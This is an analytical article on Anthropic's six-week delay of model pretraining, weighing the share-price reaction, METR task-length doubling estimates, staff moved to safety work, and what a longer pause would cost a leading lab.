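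Moving staff may cost Anthropic more than the six-week delay. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The 150 engineers who moved in April had mostly been working on products.

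Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new model that "advances the frontier" to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

### Why the share price proves little

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. The rise alone does not show that investors liked the delay.

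Economists who study how news affects a share price first estimate how much the price would have moved anyway, given what the whole market did that day. They then compare the rest of the movement with the stock's usual daily movements. Both steps normally require months of trading data, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement. They had also risen sharply by then, to almost $14 above the top of the $70 to $78 range the company had proposed for the listing.

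The effect of a six-week delay would be hard to detect even in the price of a well-established stock. If the delay pushed back every future profit by six weeks, and investors expected a return of 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1% less, a change that ordinary daily movements could easily hide. The loss would be greater if customers left for a rival, but nobody could have known by that afternoon whether they would.

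The price rose by about 15 times the estimated fall, so something else must have affected it. The weekend before, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated or mistaken, but investors who believed them would have valued the company more highly. Amodei's essay also proposed regulation that some investors may have expected to suit the leading lab.

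More than half of the gain came after the market opened, when the delay was already public. Investors may have needed a few hours to read and consider an essay of more than 4,000 words. They may also have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt secure in its lead. If so, the rise would be encouraging for a leader that wants to pause, but weak evidence that investors would react the same way to a pause by a company in third place.

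### How much progress six weeks is worth

In November 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The doubling rate can be used to estimate roughly how much progress a developer would lose by delaying training.

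There are about 110 days in 3.6 months, so six weeks is 42 ÷ 110, or 0.38 of a doubling, and 2^0.38 is about 1.30. If all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would give up a 30% increase in task length. For example, its best model might manage 20-hour tasks when it would otherwise have managed 26-hour tasks. The same calculation for the 14-day wait gives 0.13 of a doubling, or an increase of about 9%.

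Both percentages are upper limits on the progress lost to the pauses themselves, because neither pause stops progress entirely. METR's trend reflects improvements from every stage of development, and Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of one model. It could still improve existing models with RL and build better tools around them. Researchers could also use the extra weeks to plan the postponed run more carefully, which might recover some of the lost time.

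The 14-day wait restricts Anthropic even less. Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model, so it loses only the extra help the new one would have given during those two weeks. That loss is very small if the new model is only a little better. It grows as models get better at research, which is also when the wait would be most useful.

These limits don't account for the staff who moved. If more than 100 experienced people spend a year on safety instead of building models, that could set Anthropic back more than the delay does. The limits also don't allow for an extension, which Amodei said would happen if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

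Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. On those figures, a leading lab could delay once by six weeks and stay ahead, but it would probably lose first place after two or three such delays in a row if its rivals carried on.

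### A mild test

On the encouraging interpretation, investors will tolerate a short delay by a leading company that explains it in advance. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after listing, and its shares didn't fall. LinkedIn had also got through a two-month freeze in its first year as a listed company. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

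In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

The evidence better fits the sceptical interpretation that nobody has yet tried a pause that costs investors much. Anthropic announced the delay after it had collected the $81 billion, when it was least dependent on investors' approval. It kept selling its existing models and probably had other uses for the chips. The founders had secured their control before the company had any public shareholders. A company with less cash, or one whose founders could lose a vote, would have risked more by making the same announcement.

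A six-month halt would be a much harder test. If all progress stopped for that long, the lab would miss 1.7 doublings in task length at METR's rate, and its best model would manage tasks less than a third as long as it otherwise would have. Customers could leave without notice, and the computing bills for those months would come to about $35 billion. Employees' shares would fall, and rivals would offer them jobs. Anthropic's shareholders still couldn't vote to end the halt, but the founders might decide to end it.

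Anthropic may face a smaller test in January if Amodei and his colleagues decide that its work is not yet secure or well aligned enough to start pretraining. They would then have to tell shareholders that six weeks was not enough. The company has published no standard for security or alignment that it must meet before pretraining, so the decision will depend on their judgment.
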